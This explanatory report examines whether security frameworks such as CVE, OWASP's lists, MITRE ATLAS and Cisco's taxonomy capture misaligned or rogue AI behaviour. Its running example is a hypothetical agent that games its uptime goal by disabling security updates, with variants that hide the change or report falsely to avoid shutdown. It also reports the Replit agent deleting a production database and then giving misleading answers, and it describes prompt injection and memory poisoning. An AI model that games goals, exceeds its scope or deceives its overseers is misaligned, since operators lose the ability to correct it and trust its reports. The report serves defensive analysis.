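# Do security frameworks capture rogue and catastrophic AI behaviour?

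## What are security frameworks, and what counts as rogue or catastrophic AI behaviour?

Security frameworks are the shared catalogues, matrices, scoring systems and guidance documents that security teams use to name, rank and counter threats to computer systems. They developed around attacks in which someone exploits a flaw in a system to steal, alter or break something. Their maintainers have begun to extend them to artificial intelligence, but an AI system that acts on its own may do damage that nobody planned and no intruder caused. Whether the frameworks cover such damage depends a good deal on what their basic terms mean.

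### What security protects, and from what

Security teams sort harm by whether it damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), a rulebook for federal agencies from the US standards institute NIST, defines a loss of confidentiality as unauthorised disclosure, a loss of integrity as unauthorised modification or destruction, and a loss of availability as disruption of access or use. A thief who copies a hospital's patient records damages confidentiality. He damages integrity if he changes the blood types in them, and availability if he locks the staff out until they pay.

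A weakness is a general type of flaw. MITRE's *About CWE* describes it as a condition in software, hardware or a service that could, in some circumstances, help to introduce vulnerabilities. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, publishes the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of weaknesses that designers can use to remove them before a product ships, when removal is cheap. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, gives the example of SQL injection, in which a program passes user input straight to its database, so an attacker can run database commands by typing them into a form. A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular product, such as an SQL injection flaw in the search box of version 3 of a web shop.

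Published definitions of a vulnerability do not always require an attacker. The current definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) begins with "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", which implies an attacker. But it continues with conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of security policy, without mentioning an exploit. NIST's online glossary collects more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability* from different standards. Several cover a weakness that someone may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger", and one is broad enough to include any software error that causes unintended behaviour. The common complaint that security vocabulary presupposes an enemy is therefore too strong as a claim about these definitions, though it fits everyday practice better.

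The same looseness appears in threat models. A threat model states who or what could cause harm, by what route, and to what. For the web shop, that could be a thief using the search box to steal customers' card numbers. NIST's *threat modeling* entry defines the activity as risk assessment that models the "attack and defense sides" of a system, which assumes two parties. *What is threat modeling?*, from the Threat Modeling Manifesto written by fifteen practitioners, instead asks what the team is building, what can go wrong with it, how to respond, and whether the response was good enough. None of these questions requires an enemy, and the manifesto lists exaggerated attention to adversaries among the habits that undermine threat modeling. A team that follows it could include "our own AI agent misunderstands its job" under what can go wrong, though teams may not do so in practice.

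### Catalogues, ranked lists and matrices

Most of the frameworks that matter here take one of three forms.

A vulnerability catalogue gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own identifier, so that software makers, customers and government agencies can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The best known is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a voluntary international effort in which authorised organisations, many of them the makers of the affected products, assign the identifiers and publish the records. Under the CVE Program's rules, each record must identify at least one affected product and should identify the versions that contain a fix, which customers need to know in order to act.

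A ranked risk list helps developers decide which risks to address first. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, describes its Top 10 as an awareness document that represents a broad consensus on the most critical risks to web applications. Each entry is a class of flaw rather than an individual case, and the entries change as threats do. *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* (Underhill, 2025) reports that the 2025 edition added two categories and expanded its coverage of supply chains. OWASP also publishes lists for AI systems.

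An attack matrix is a table of what attackers want and how they get it. MITRE's *Get Started* page for ATT&CK, the matrix most security teams know, defines a tactic as the attacker's reason for an action and a technique as the means. For example, gaining a first foothold in a network is a tactic, and sending an employee a deceptive email is one technique for it. Defenders use the matrix to write detection rules, compare reports of intrusions and rehearse attacks on themselves. ATT&CK documents only behaviour observed in the real world, and MITRE warns users not to treat it as complete. A sister matrix, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems in the same way, but includes realistic demonstrations by security researchers as well as real attacks (MITRE, 2023).

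### The agent that turned off the updates

A small example shows what is different about AI. An operator gives an AI agent (a system built around a language model that can plan and use software tools by itself) the goal of maximising a server's uptime, the share of the time for which the server is running. The agent has the access it needs to manage the machine. Security updates often require a restart, which reduces uptime, so the agent disables them. This leaves the server with security flaws that the updates would have fixed. The example comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

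On the day of the change, confidentiality is intact because nobody has read anything they should not have, and availability has gone up. Whether integrity is intact is arguable. The agent modified the server's settings but had permission to do so, so whether the modification was "unauthorised" depends on whether that permission belongs to the account or covers only the purpose for which the operator granted it. Any damage comes later, if an intruder exploits a vulnerability that an update would have fixed.

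Researchers call the agent's trick specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of an objective in a way that defeats its purpose. This is one form of misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or operators intend. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention two related failures. An agent may over-optimise, taking extreme steps towards its goal because nobody has enforced clear boundaries, or it may misread an ambiguous instruction. An observer who sees only that the updates are off will struggle to tell these failures apart.

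The security company Trend Micro argues in a series of posts that observing behaviour is still the best test available, because modern systems are too complex for anyone to inspect the cause of each action. It proposes two questions: is the system acting contrary to express goals, policies and requirements, and is it acting dangerously? On the first question, the uptime agent fully served its express goal. It broke a policy only if someone had written down that the server must install its updates, and operators often leave such rules unwritten because a human administrator wouldn't need to be told.

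Loss of control goes much further than misalignment. It means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The uptime agent is misaligned but fully under control, since an administrator who notices the change can reverse it in a minute. If the agent turned the updates off again each time, hid the setting, or reported that all was well to avoid being shut down, the operator would be losing control of it. The agencies' guidance warns that some AI systems have shown a capacity for this sort of deception.

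### Malicious, subverted and accidental

Trend Micro defines rogue AI as AI systems that act "against the interests of their creators, users, or humanity in general". It divides them by cause into malicious, subverted and accidental rogues. The variations on the uptime example below show the difference between the three. In each one, the server's updates end up turned off.

In the malicious version, an attacker installs an AI program on the server, and it disables the updates so that the attacker keeps access. The program does what its maker designed it to do, so it is rogue only from the victim's point of view. Trend Micro's own example is a small language model that an attacker plants on people's computers, disguised as a system update. It reads emails and documents and sends back only what looks valuable.

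In the subverted version, the agent belongs to the server's operator, but an attacker has made it act against its design and serve the attacker instead. The attacker might hide an instruction in a log file that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection, or corrupt the data used to train the model.

In the accidental version, the operator's own agent disables the updates without any attacker's involvement, because doing so raises the number the operator told it to raise.

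Accidental rogue behaviour is the hard case for security frameworks. Much of a defender's work is finding out who is attacking, with what resources and by what route, but here there is no attacker. An attack matrix classifies actions by the adversary's reason for them, while the agent's reason is the task it was given. Detection tools look for signs of intrusion such as stolen passwords or unfamiliar software, and the agent uses its own account and approved tools. Removing an intruder from the network does not solve the problem either, because an agent that keeps its goal and access may well do the same thing again. Trend Micro's *Rogue AI* post on what the security community is missing notes that accidental risk often stems from a weakness, whereas the catalogues look for a vulnerability or an attack technique.

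Trend Micro's category of accidental rogues is not clearly defined, though. The company's first post counts hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with confidence, among the effects of accidental rogues, but the second post excludes them because they are always possible with such models. More importantly, the category mixes very different failures. In one of the company's cases, a staff chatbot answers a question about career development with colleagues' private salaries. This meets the definition of rogue, but any competent administrator would know to prevent it by keeping the salary file out of the chatbot's reach. In another case, an agent splits its task into smaller tasks, hands them to copies of itself, and continues until it has used up every available resource. The most extreme example is in a passage that Trend Micro quotes from an MIT risk database, about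 misaligned systems that use manipulation or deception to seek power or to spread. Failures are harder to address the more the system itself finds a harmful route to its goal, and the uptime agent falls somewhere in the middle.

Some practitioners reject the category entirely. In *What Trend Micro gets wrong about Rogue AI*, Kranz argues that there is no such thing as rogue AI, and that the security industry has long dealt with dual-use technology, which serves both defenders and attackers. This is a fair reply for malicious and subverted systems, where a person uses the AI as a tool and the AI mainly changes the speed and scale of the attack. It applies less well to accidental rogue AI, where there is no attacker.

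### Rogue is one thing, catastrophic another

"Rogue" refers to whose interests an AI system acts against, and "catastrophic" to how much harm results. The two are easily confused, but most rogue acts are likely to be small. If the uptime agent disables updates on a test machine that holds no data and has no connection to anything else, it is just as misaligned as before but does almost no harm.

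An AI system can contribute to a catastrophe without having aims that conflict with its instructions. Someone who wants to kill many people might get help with a pathogen from a model that does what its user asks. Trend Micro's definition mentions humanity in general, so it is broad enough to count that model as rogue too, even though the intention is entirely human. A safeguard against misaligned goals would not prevent this misuse, nor would a safeguard against misuse, such as a check on who may ask for what, stop the uptime agent.

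Security frameworks set a lower bar for "catastrophic" harm than AI researchers do. NIST rates the potential impact of a breach as low, moderate or high. High means a severe or catastrophic effect on an organisation's operations, its assets or individuals, with examples ranging from major financial loss to loss of life. Because high is the top level, a breach that stopped an agency from carrying out one of its main functions would get the same rating as one that killed a million people. The catastrophic harm that worries AI researchers is on the scale of mass casualties or lasting damage to society, and is often irreversible.

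NIST's scheme rightly rates a system in advance by the worst harm a loss could cause, which debates about rogue AI tend to overlook. In one of its worked examples, the system that controls electricity distribution for a large military installation is rated high for both integrity and availability. An agent that neglected updates there would be making the same mistake as the agent on the test machine, but the potential harm would be greater.

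### What it means to capture a behaviour

People who disagree about whether security frameworks capture rogue AI often mean different things by "capture". The word can mean at least four things.

| Sense of "capture" | What a framework has to provide | In the uptime case |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | A term that picks out the behaviour | "Specification gaming", or something equally specific |
| Recording | Entries for particular cases | This agent disabled updates on this server, on this date, with these results |
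| Ranking | A measure of severity | Low for an isolated test machine, high for a power grid |
| Safeguarding | A pointer to something that prevents or limits the harm | Take away the agent's right to change update settings |

The safeguard in the last row is an instance of least privilege, the old rule of giving a user or program only the access its task requires. A good safeguard can stop a behaviour that nobody has named or catalogued, which is why the four senses need to be kept separate. Naming a behaviour does not by itself prevent it, and a ranked list can put a danger at the top without including a single case of it. Records take the longest to appear because somebody must first notice the behaviour and then decide that it belongs in the catalogue. Neither is certain when an agent has only changed a setting it was allowed to change.

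## Do the OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS have a place for misaligned behaviour?

In October 2024, Trend Micro argued that the OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS do not have a place for misaligned behaviour, in the fourth post of its series on rogue AI. OWASP and MITRE have both added a good deal since then, so some parts of the argument are more out of date than others.

### The argument of October 2024

The company sells security products, and its post concludes that organisations should update their risk models because AI gives attackers more to attack. That conclusion warrants some caution, but anyone can check the argument against the frameworks.

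Trend Micro found that rogue AI was related to almost every entry in OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models, with Model Theft (the copying of a proprietary model) as the likely exception. Yet the list had no entry for misalignment itself, which Trend Micro describes as an AI that someone has compromised or that behaves in an unintended way. The list did cover possible causes of misalignment, such as prompt injection, a poisoned model or an insecure plugin. It also covered possible results, such as an outage, a leak of sensitive information, or Excessive Agency, the list's term for a model that takes actions with unintended consequences.

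The causes in this account are all attacks or technical flaws. None is a badly chosen goal, so the list omits the cause of the uptime agent's behaviour. This makes the argument in the post stronger than it is presented there.

Trend Micro praises the list's safeguards but objects that OWASP does not separate intended from unintended harm. It mentions one exception, OWASP's separate governance checklist, which describes shadow AI (AI systems used outside an organisation's oversight) as the most pressing "non-adversary" threat for many organisations. OWASP therefore had the idea of a threat without an adversary in 2024 but had not carried it over into the ranked list.

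Trend Micro's post criticises ATLAS more narrowly than its title suggests. ATLAS already included prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and model poisoning, each of which can turn an organisation's AI system against it. Trend Micro therefore accepted that ATLAS and its parent matrix, ATT&CK, deal with subverted rogues. It added that a subverted agent is also a technique in its own right, because whoever controls one can use it to carry out almost anything else in ATT&CK. It found that the matrices lacked the malicious rogue, an attacker's own AI system planted inside a victim's network, but said that nobody had yet seen a case. The omission is understandable because the matrices are based on evidence. This part of the post barely mentions accidental rogues, which are the harder problem.

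The conclusion is that no framework combined cause with attack context. Cause means who or what brought about the harm and whether it was intentional, a distinction Trend Micro found in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of published AI risks. Attack context means who is attacking whom, and with whose resources. For instance, an attacker might target a company's AI system to subvert it, or use an AI system subverted elsewhere to target the company as a whole.

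The missing link is a stronger criticism of the frameworks as aids to investigation than as aids to prevention. Suppose that the uptime agent disables updates on two servers, on the first because of an attacker's hidden instruction and on the second without any prompting. The settings look the same afterwards, and the record of the agent's actions may too. The operator could have prevented both cases without knowing their causes, by removing the agent's right to change update settings. But the security team needs to know the cause to respond correctly. In the first case, it has to find the planted instruction and check what else the agent read and did. In the second, there is no attacker, and the team has to rewrite the agent's goal. A team that guesses wrong will either hunt for an intruder who does not exist or leave a real one in place.

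It is also unfair to part of the security community. Microsoft published a taxonomy of machine-learning failures in 2019 that covered unintentional failures as well as deliberate attacks, and it listed reward hacking among the unintentional ones. Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system that pursues a numerical reward, so the uptime agent is close to a textbook case. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario report in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched OWASP's list for agents, that Microsoft's later work on the failure modes of agents refers to OWASP's own catalogue of agent threats. Microsoft's security researchers had therefore described the problem five years before Trend Micro called it missing, but they had not got it into OWASP's list or ATLAS.

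### Why an attack matrix struggles without an attacker

Part of the difficulty is that the matrix sorts actions by the attacker's aim. An analyst could treat the uptime agent as the attacker, but "maximise uptime" is not an intruder's goal, and a matrix could not include a column for every goal an operator might give an agent.

Another difficulty is that ATLAS draws its evidence from attacks, either real ones or tests by red teams, the specialists who attack a system with its owner's consent. MITRE highlights, for example, an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, which led to losses of more than $77 million. Such evidence protects defenders from speculation. But a case of misaligned behaviour will reach MITRE only if the operator notices it, considers it a security matter and finds an attack to report.

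ATLAS's scale of evidence follows the same logic. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the matrix now grades each technique by maturity. A "feasible" technique has worked in a research setting, and a "demonstrated" one has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system. For the top grade, "realized", a threat actor must have used the technique in a real incident. If an agent wiped out a company's records without any prompting, the incident would be real, but the behaviour could not be graded "realized" because no threat actor was involved.

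Security controls mostly check whether an account may do a particular thing, so an agent that misbehaves within its permissions passes the check. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from a security vendor, describes a fictional agent called Indexer, which maintains a company's internal search index. Indexer reads a document suggesting that documents with little engagement do not serve users, and adopts the idea as part of its task. Security advisories get few readers, so Indexer marks them as low-relevance, and they drop out of the search results. A compliance review then misses a known vulnerability. The investigators find no exploit, malicious code or breach of policy.

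In Snyk's story the document was planted, which makes Indexer a subverted agent. But an honest memo from a colleague containing the same sentences would have had the same effect, and Indexer's access records would have been the same.

Snyk also cites a case from 2012, long before AI agents. A faulty software deployment left one of the trading firm Knight Capital's servers running old code, and its automated system made unintended trades that cost $440 million in 45 minutes. Every trade was valid and authorised, and there was no attacker, so a matrix of attackers' methods would have had no natural place for the incident. The case shows that authorised actions can do enormous damage, but the cause was an ordinary software error rather than misalignment, so it does not show that AI agents will behave like this.

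### Excessive Agency in the list for language models

OWASP's lists can cover misaligned behaviour more easily, because an entry describes a class of risk and does not require an attacker with a goal. The closest entry in the list for language models is Excessive Agency. It was eighth in the edition that Trend Micro examined, which attributed the problem to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy.

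The uptime agent has all of these. It has a tool that can turn off updates, though its job does not require one. Its account is allowed to change the update settings, and nobody has to approve the change before it takes effect. Removing any one of these would probably have kept the updates on, even if the operator had not foreseen why the agent might turn them off. For this entry, Trend Micro recommends suitable limits on access and a human in the loop, and both would work here.

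OWASP kept Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and moved it up to sixth. John Sotiropoulos, who helped found the list and later co-led the one for agents, reproduces the ten entries in *Agentic Security* (2026), a slide deck for a NIST event. He explains there that models acquire agency through extensions, tools and plugins, and that an agent calls the model repeatedly, using earlier outputs to guide later actions. Misinformation and Unbounded Consumption now appear as headings, and Model Theft and Overreliance no longer do. There is still no entry for misalignment, so the literal claim that this list lacks one has held up. The 2025 edition appears to have still been in use in mid-2026, since *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a July paper on guardrails (filters that screen what goes into and comes out of an AI system), cites Excessive Agency under its 2025 number.

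The Excessive Agency entry does not name what the uptime agent did, but it suggests a way of stopping it. Whether the omission matters depends on what the entry is for.

Least privilege works less well if the agent needs the power it misuses. Suppose the operator also wants the agent to manage the updates and pick quiet hours for the restarts. The agent now needs permission to postpone updates, and a person who had to approve every postponement might as well do the scheduling. The agent can put off each update for a plausible reason and never install any. None of its permissions is excessive, so least privilege would not remove any of them. The fault is in the goal, which rewards uptime and gives no weight to security. Many useful agents are probably closer to this case than to the first, since people deploy agents to hand over decisions.

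### Rogue Agents in the list for agents

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that OWASP's project had already dealt with excessive agency but had to go deeper into the security of agents. The result was the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released on 9 December 2025 after work by more than 100 experts. Most of its ten entries concern attacks, such as hijacking an agent's goal, poisoning its memory or forging messages between agents, and the last entry (ASI10) is Rogue Agents.

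This entry answers the complaint of 2024 only if an agent can be "rogue" without anyone having compromised it. The list's own leaders have sometimes tied the entry to compromise and sometimes not. The overview in Sotiropoulos's slides, labelled "Release Candidate", refers to "compromised or malicious agents" that deviate from their goals, collude, copy themselves or hijack workflows. A later slide, on ASI10 alone, describes an agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised", and gives behavioural drift as a possible cause alongside repeated injections and compromised components. The launch post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues sums up the entry as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and does not mention compromise.

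Other accounts of the entry differ in the same way. Tenable (2025), a security company, describes rogue agents as compromised agents that exhibit misalignment. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes them as "compromised or misaligned". Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* contains both versions. A figure uses "compromised or malicious", while the text describes an agent that a bad actor has compromised or that has become misaligned through cumulative errors. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a review of guidance on systems with several agents, shortens the entry to "rogue agent misalignment".

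The example OWASP's leaders chose is a better guide to what ASI10 covers than any of these phrases. Both the slides and the launch post illustrate the entry with an incident at Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs software for its users. In Sotiropoulos's account, the agent invented a maintenance task for itself, ran a command that deleted a production database, and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. Nobody had attacked the agent, so if ASI10 required a compromised agent, its leading example would not qualify. The broader reading is therefore more convincing, although a developer who sees only the narrower wording could reasonably conclude that ASI10 is about intruders.

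People who apply the list to real cases also seem to need the broader reading. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of AI agent failures, labels its records with OWASP's codes and sets a rule for each code. A record gets ASI10 if an agent behaves harmfully or deceptively "outside its intended function or authorized scope". The rule also covers agents that an adversary operates, but it does not require an adversary.

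The "or" in that rule is useful. The uptime agent had permission to change the update settings, so it is debatable whether it exceeded its authorised scope. It is much clearer that the operator did not intend it to leave the server open to attack. Under the registry's rule, that is enough if the change was harmful, which would be doubtful on an isolated test machine.

*The Agent Incident Registry* found at least one applicable code for each of the 451 records within the agentic list's scope. This is good evidence that the list works as an index, but weaker evidence that each entry describes a distinct problem, since 350 of those records have more than one code.

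PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a vendor's summary of the entry, contains an even closer match to the uptime agent. It lists reward hacking among the patterns to look for, and describes an agent told to minimise costs that deletes the production backups because this saves the most money. Deleting backups lowers costs immediately and does harm only if they are needed later, much as skipping a security update preserves uptime now and does harm only if an intruder turns up.

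Like ASI10, Cascading Failures (ASI08) can include accidents. It covers a fault or a malicious event that spreads from one agent to others. In Sotiropoulos's example, an intrusion-detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack, and other agents respond by isolating networks and shutting down services. The outage is the same whether an attacker or the agent's own hallucination caused the false alarm.

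### What ASI10 tells an operator to do

Naming a risk is of limited use unless it leads to a safeguard. Sotiropoulos recommends strict limits on tools, isolated environments and approval for individual actions. To detect problems, he recommends monitoring for drift and unexpected tool use, keeping detailed logs, and running red-team exercises that include rogue behaviour. He also advises operators to treat an agent's odd behaviour as a possible insider threat, meaning harm from someone who already has legitimate access. For the first version of the uptime agent, the preventive measures are much the same as those for Excessive Agency.

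Some vendor advice fits an intruder better than a misaligned agent. Palo Alto Networks lists four measures for ASI10. Two are to stop the agent from sending sensitive data to outsiders and to block its contact with command-and-control servers, the machines attackers use to steer computers they have broken into. The uptime agent neither sends out sensitive data nor contacts such servers. The other two are to flag behaviour that departs from the agent's normal role and to be able to cut off its access. Both are relevant, but flagging is difficult to apply to an agent whose normal role is to change settings.

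Snyk proposes a more direct remedy. Developers would write the agent's purpose into a manifest, a file that specifies which inputs the agent should use, how it should use its tools and what it should produce. The surrounding software then rejects anything else, even if the agent's permissions would allow it. A manifest for the uptime agent could allow it to restart failed services but forbid any change to the update settings. The operator would have to foresee the trick or keep the list of permitted actions narrow enough to exclude unforeseen tricks. Snyk admits that the practice is still emerging and that most teams have never written such a specification for any system.

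A manifest would not help with the update agent that keeps postponing updates, because postponing them is part of its job. Another of Snyk's ideas, meant for agents such as Indexer, is more promising. It is to monitor the pattern of results over time, since no single decision looks wrong. For updates, this could be as simple as an alarm for any server that has gone more than a month without one. The alarm would catch both versions of the uptime agent, as well as a forgetful human administrator, without anyone having to work out what the agent was trying to do. But somebody must first decide that missing updates are worth counting, which is easy for a familiar harm like this one and much harder for a harm that operators have never seen.

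Listing a behaviour does not mean that security tools will check for it. The risk taxonomy in *SingGuard-NSFA* covers eight of the ten entries in OWASP's 2025 list for language models, including Excessive Agency. It covers six of the ten in the agentic list, but not Rogue Agents. The omission is understandable, because a filter is better at recognising a malicious instruction than a series of individually reasonable actions that are harmful together. Buyers should still check which entries a product covers if it is said to follow OWASP's list.

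### ATLAS since 2024

ATLAS has changed a lot since Trend Micro's post. In October 2025, version 5.0.0 had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS. Version 5.1.0 followed in November with 16 tactics and 84 techniques, according to both *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a study of what insurers cover, and Vectra AI's vendor guide, *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Vectra AI counted 42 case studies by then and reports that a February 2026 update added more techniques for agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, May 2026) describes a programme with industry partners that had contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. It also says that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases, so any total goes out of date quickly.

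The agent techniques that MITRE ATLAS added in October 2025 made its matrix larger but did not necessarily broaden its scope. They include Modify AI Agent Configuration and AI Agent Context Poisoning, which has one variant for the agent's memory and another for the conversation thread. In both techniques, an attacker acts on the agent. In the uptime example, the agent itself modifies the configuration and harms the server.

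Cunningham and Dotter recognise that agents make decisions and take actions with less human oversight, which they say creates opportunities for adversaries and new risks for organisations. But they describe ATLAS as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques, and of mitigations, for attacks on AI-enabled systems. A knowledge base of that kind has no place for incidents that involve no attack.

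The subverted version of the uptime agent fits easily. An analyst can record the prompt injection, and also context poisoning if the attacker's instruction stays in the agent's memory. A red team might even get something like the accidental version into ATLAS by finding wording that reliably leads such agents to disable updates. The entry would describe how to provoke the behaviour, but not how often agents do the same thing unprovoked, which is what the operator of an unattacked server needs to know.

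The criticism of ATLAS is therefore correct for accidental rogues, but it is debatable whether MITRE should act on it. People use ATLAS to hunt for intruders and rehearse attacks. Every entry is something an attacker could do, and adding accidents would make the list less useful for both purposes. The problem arises when an organisation treats ATLAS as a complete list of what can go wrong with its AI systems.

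### Cisco's attempt to combine security and safety

If attack catalogues leave out accidents, one solution is to put security and safety into a single framework. Cisco, which makes networking and security products, tried this in December 2025 with its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025). The report defines AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on their availability and damage to their integrity. It defines AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably and "in alignment with human values", which clearly covers misaligned behaviour.

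The accidental rogue is harder to find in the taxonomy that follows. The security half has 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. Chang and colleagues define the objectives as the high-level goals of attackers, so this half inherits the main limitation of ATLAS, which is that it requires an attacker. The safety half lists 25 types of harmful content, including hate speech, malware, unauthorised medical advice and hallucinations. These do not require an attacker, which is a real extension, but they describe what a system produces, and the uptime agent changes a setting without producing any harmful content. The taxonomy reduces the broad definition of safety to a list for content moderation, and neither half covers the accidental rogue.

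Chang and colleagues' comparison of their framework with its rivals shows the same narrowing. They rate each framework on seven dimensions, including content safety, supply chain and coverage of several types of media. Cisco's framework gets a "yes" on all seven, while ATLAS gets a "no" on four and OWASP on three. None of the seven is about AI systems that do harm on their own initiative, so a framework could get a "yes" on every dimension without covering such harm. The "no" for ATLAS on systems with multiple agents and tools also seems harsh, because MITRE had added agent techniques two months earlier. Chang and colleagues planned to publish a separate taxonomy for agents soon afterwards, and the missing cases would fit naturally there.

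### Where the uptime agent ends up

The table below places the accidental version of the uptime agent in each of these frameworks.

| Framework | Nearest entry | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP list for language models (2025) | Excessive Agency | Well, if the agent has more power than its job requires; poorly, if it misuses power that it needs |
| OWASP list for agents (December 2025) | Rogue Agents | Well, if "rogue" includes misaligned agents that nobody has compromised |
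| MITRE ATLAS | None without an attacker | Only the subverted version fits |
| Microsoft's taxonomy of 2019 | Reward hacking | Very well |
| Cisco's combined framework | None among the attacker goals or the content types | Its definition of safety covers the agent, but those categories do not |

If the agent also hides what it has done, for example by telling the administrator that the server is fully up to date, Rogue Agents becomes a much better match. Sotiropoulos and colleagues include concealment in their description of that entry, and their example includes the Replit agent's misleading answers. Concealment makes little difference under Excessive Agency, which concerns how much power the agent has. The most relevant safeguard against concealment is the detailed logging that Sotiropoulos recommends. But an agent with full administrator rights over a server can usually edit the logs stored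 on it, so the operator needs to keep them on a machine the agent cannot reach.

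## Can misaligned behaviour be recorded and scored as a vulnerability?

OWASP's lists and ATLAS describe kinds of danger, but security teams usually fix a particular flaw by working from a record of it, with a CVE number and a severity score. Misaligned behaviour fits badly into both the numbering and the scoring. The software around an AI model can get a CVE number fairly easily, but the model's own conduct usually cannot, and the standard scoring system relies on facts about an attacker.

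### How a flaw gets a CVE number

Someone who finds a flaw asks one of the CVE Program's numbering authorities to give it a number. The program has more than 530 of these authorities, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). The authority whose remit best fits the flaw gets the first chance to assign a number, and that authority is often the company that makes the product.

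A company usually decides first whether its own product is at fault, but it has no veto. If a flaw is already public and the company refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must get another authority to issue the number, again within 72 hours. If the flaw is not yet public and the company decides it is not a vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute.

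The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability contains two conditions separated only by a semicolon, so it is unclear whether a flaw must meet both. The narrower condition requires an exploitable weakness with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability", while the broader one requires only behaviour that allows a breach of "an explicit or implicit security policy". The table applies each condition to the accidental version of the uptime agent.

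| Condition | Does the uptime agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| A weakness in a product | Arguable: the fault could lie in the agent software, the model inside it or the goal the operator chose |
| Someone can exploit it | No: an intruder might later exploit the outdated server, but that would be a different flaw |
| Harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability | Doubtful on the day of the change |
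| Behaviour that allows a breach of security policy | Yes, if installing security updates is an implicit policy |

The agent therefore qualifies only under the broader half, and some of the more detailed rules count against it. Numbering authorities should not treat a commonly understood change of settings by an authorised user as a vulnerability, and turning off updates from an administrator's account looks very much like such a change. They also should not give numbers to products that were never publicly available, which rules out an agent that a company built for its own use.

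The most promising way to record misaligned behaviour is through the product's default settings. Under the rules, authorities should treat a default that causes surprising security behaviour as a vulnerability. If a vendor sold the agent with permission to turn off updates and did not warn its customers, that default could get a vulnerability number, but the record would describe the permission rather than what the agent did with it.

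The rules also treat the other kinds of rogue AI differently. They forbid assigning a number to general-purpose code that somebody wrote to be malicious, so an attacker's own AI program cannot have one. The authority may choose to assign one to a product that an attacker has tampered with.

The CVE rules leave some room for recording misaligned behaviour. A numbering authority may not refuse to assign a CVE number solely because a product uses AI, and it should assign one if it cannot reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort. The CVE Program calls such cases "vulnerability-like" and must consider changing its rules if a consensus forms around them.

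### Which AI flaws have received numbers

There was no such consensus in January 2025, when the CVE Program (2025) reported that a survey by its AI working group had produced "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group thought that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. The draft concentrated on prompt injection and deserialization bugs, in which loading a model file runs an attacker's code.

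A flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing software projects, shows what qualifies as a vulnerability. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page reproduces the record, which describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion that only some users may read. The record lists the affected versions, including those from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5. This case has an attacker, a public product and stolen information, all of which are missing or doubtful in the uptime case.

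Such records are rare. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57%, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Two thirds of those described ordinary flaws in the software that AI products depend on, and the rest, about 0.52% of all the records, involved attacks on AI itself. Maugeri's categories were "non-AI", "AI supply chain" and "adversarial AI", so the study could not have identified a record of unprompted misbehaviour.

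Some companies exclude model behaviour outright. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers for its own products, but its policy excludes "behavior or content", including jailbreaks and hallucinations, and directs such reports to separate safety channels. It also generally does not number flaws on its own servers, and it never numbers misconfigurations. This is stricter than the CVE Program's rules, which recommend a number for any vulnerability that could cause significant harm, whether or not customers need to act.

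Unlike OpenAI, many companies that sell AI products don't tell researchers whether they accept reports of AI flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 such companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The less a problem resembled a conventional break-in, the less likely companies were to accept a report of it. Flaws defined by a traditional security goal were in scope in 91% of cases and prompt injection in 71%, but harmful output was in scope in only 45%, jailbreaking in 27% and hallucination in 17%. Yet most of the 320 public AI incidents that the paper compared with these policies concerned content safety.

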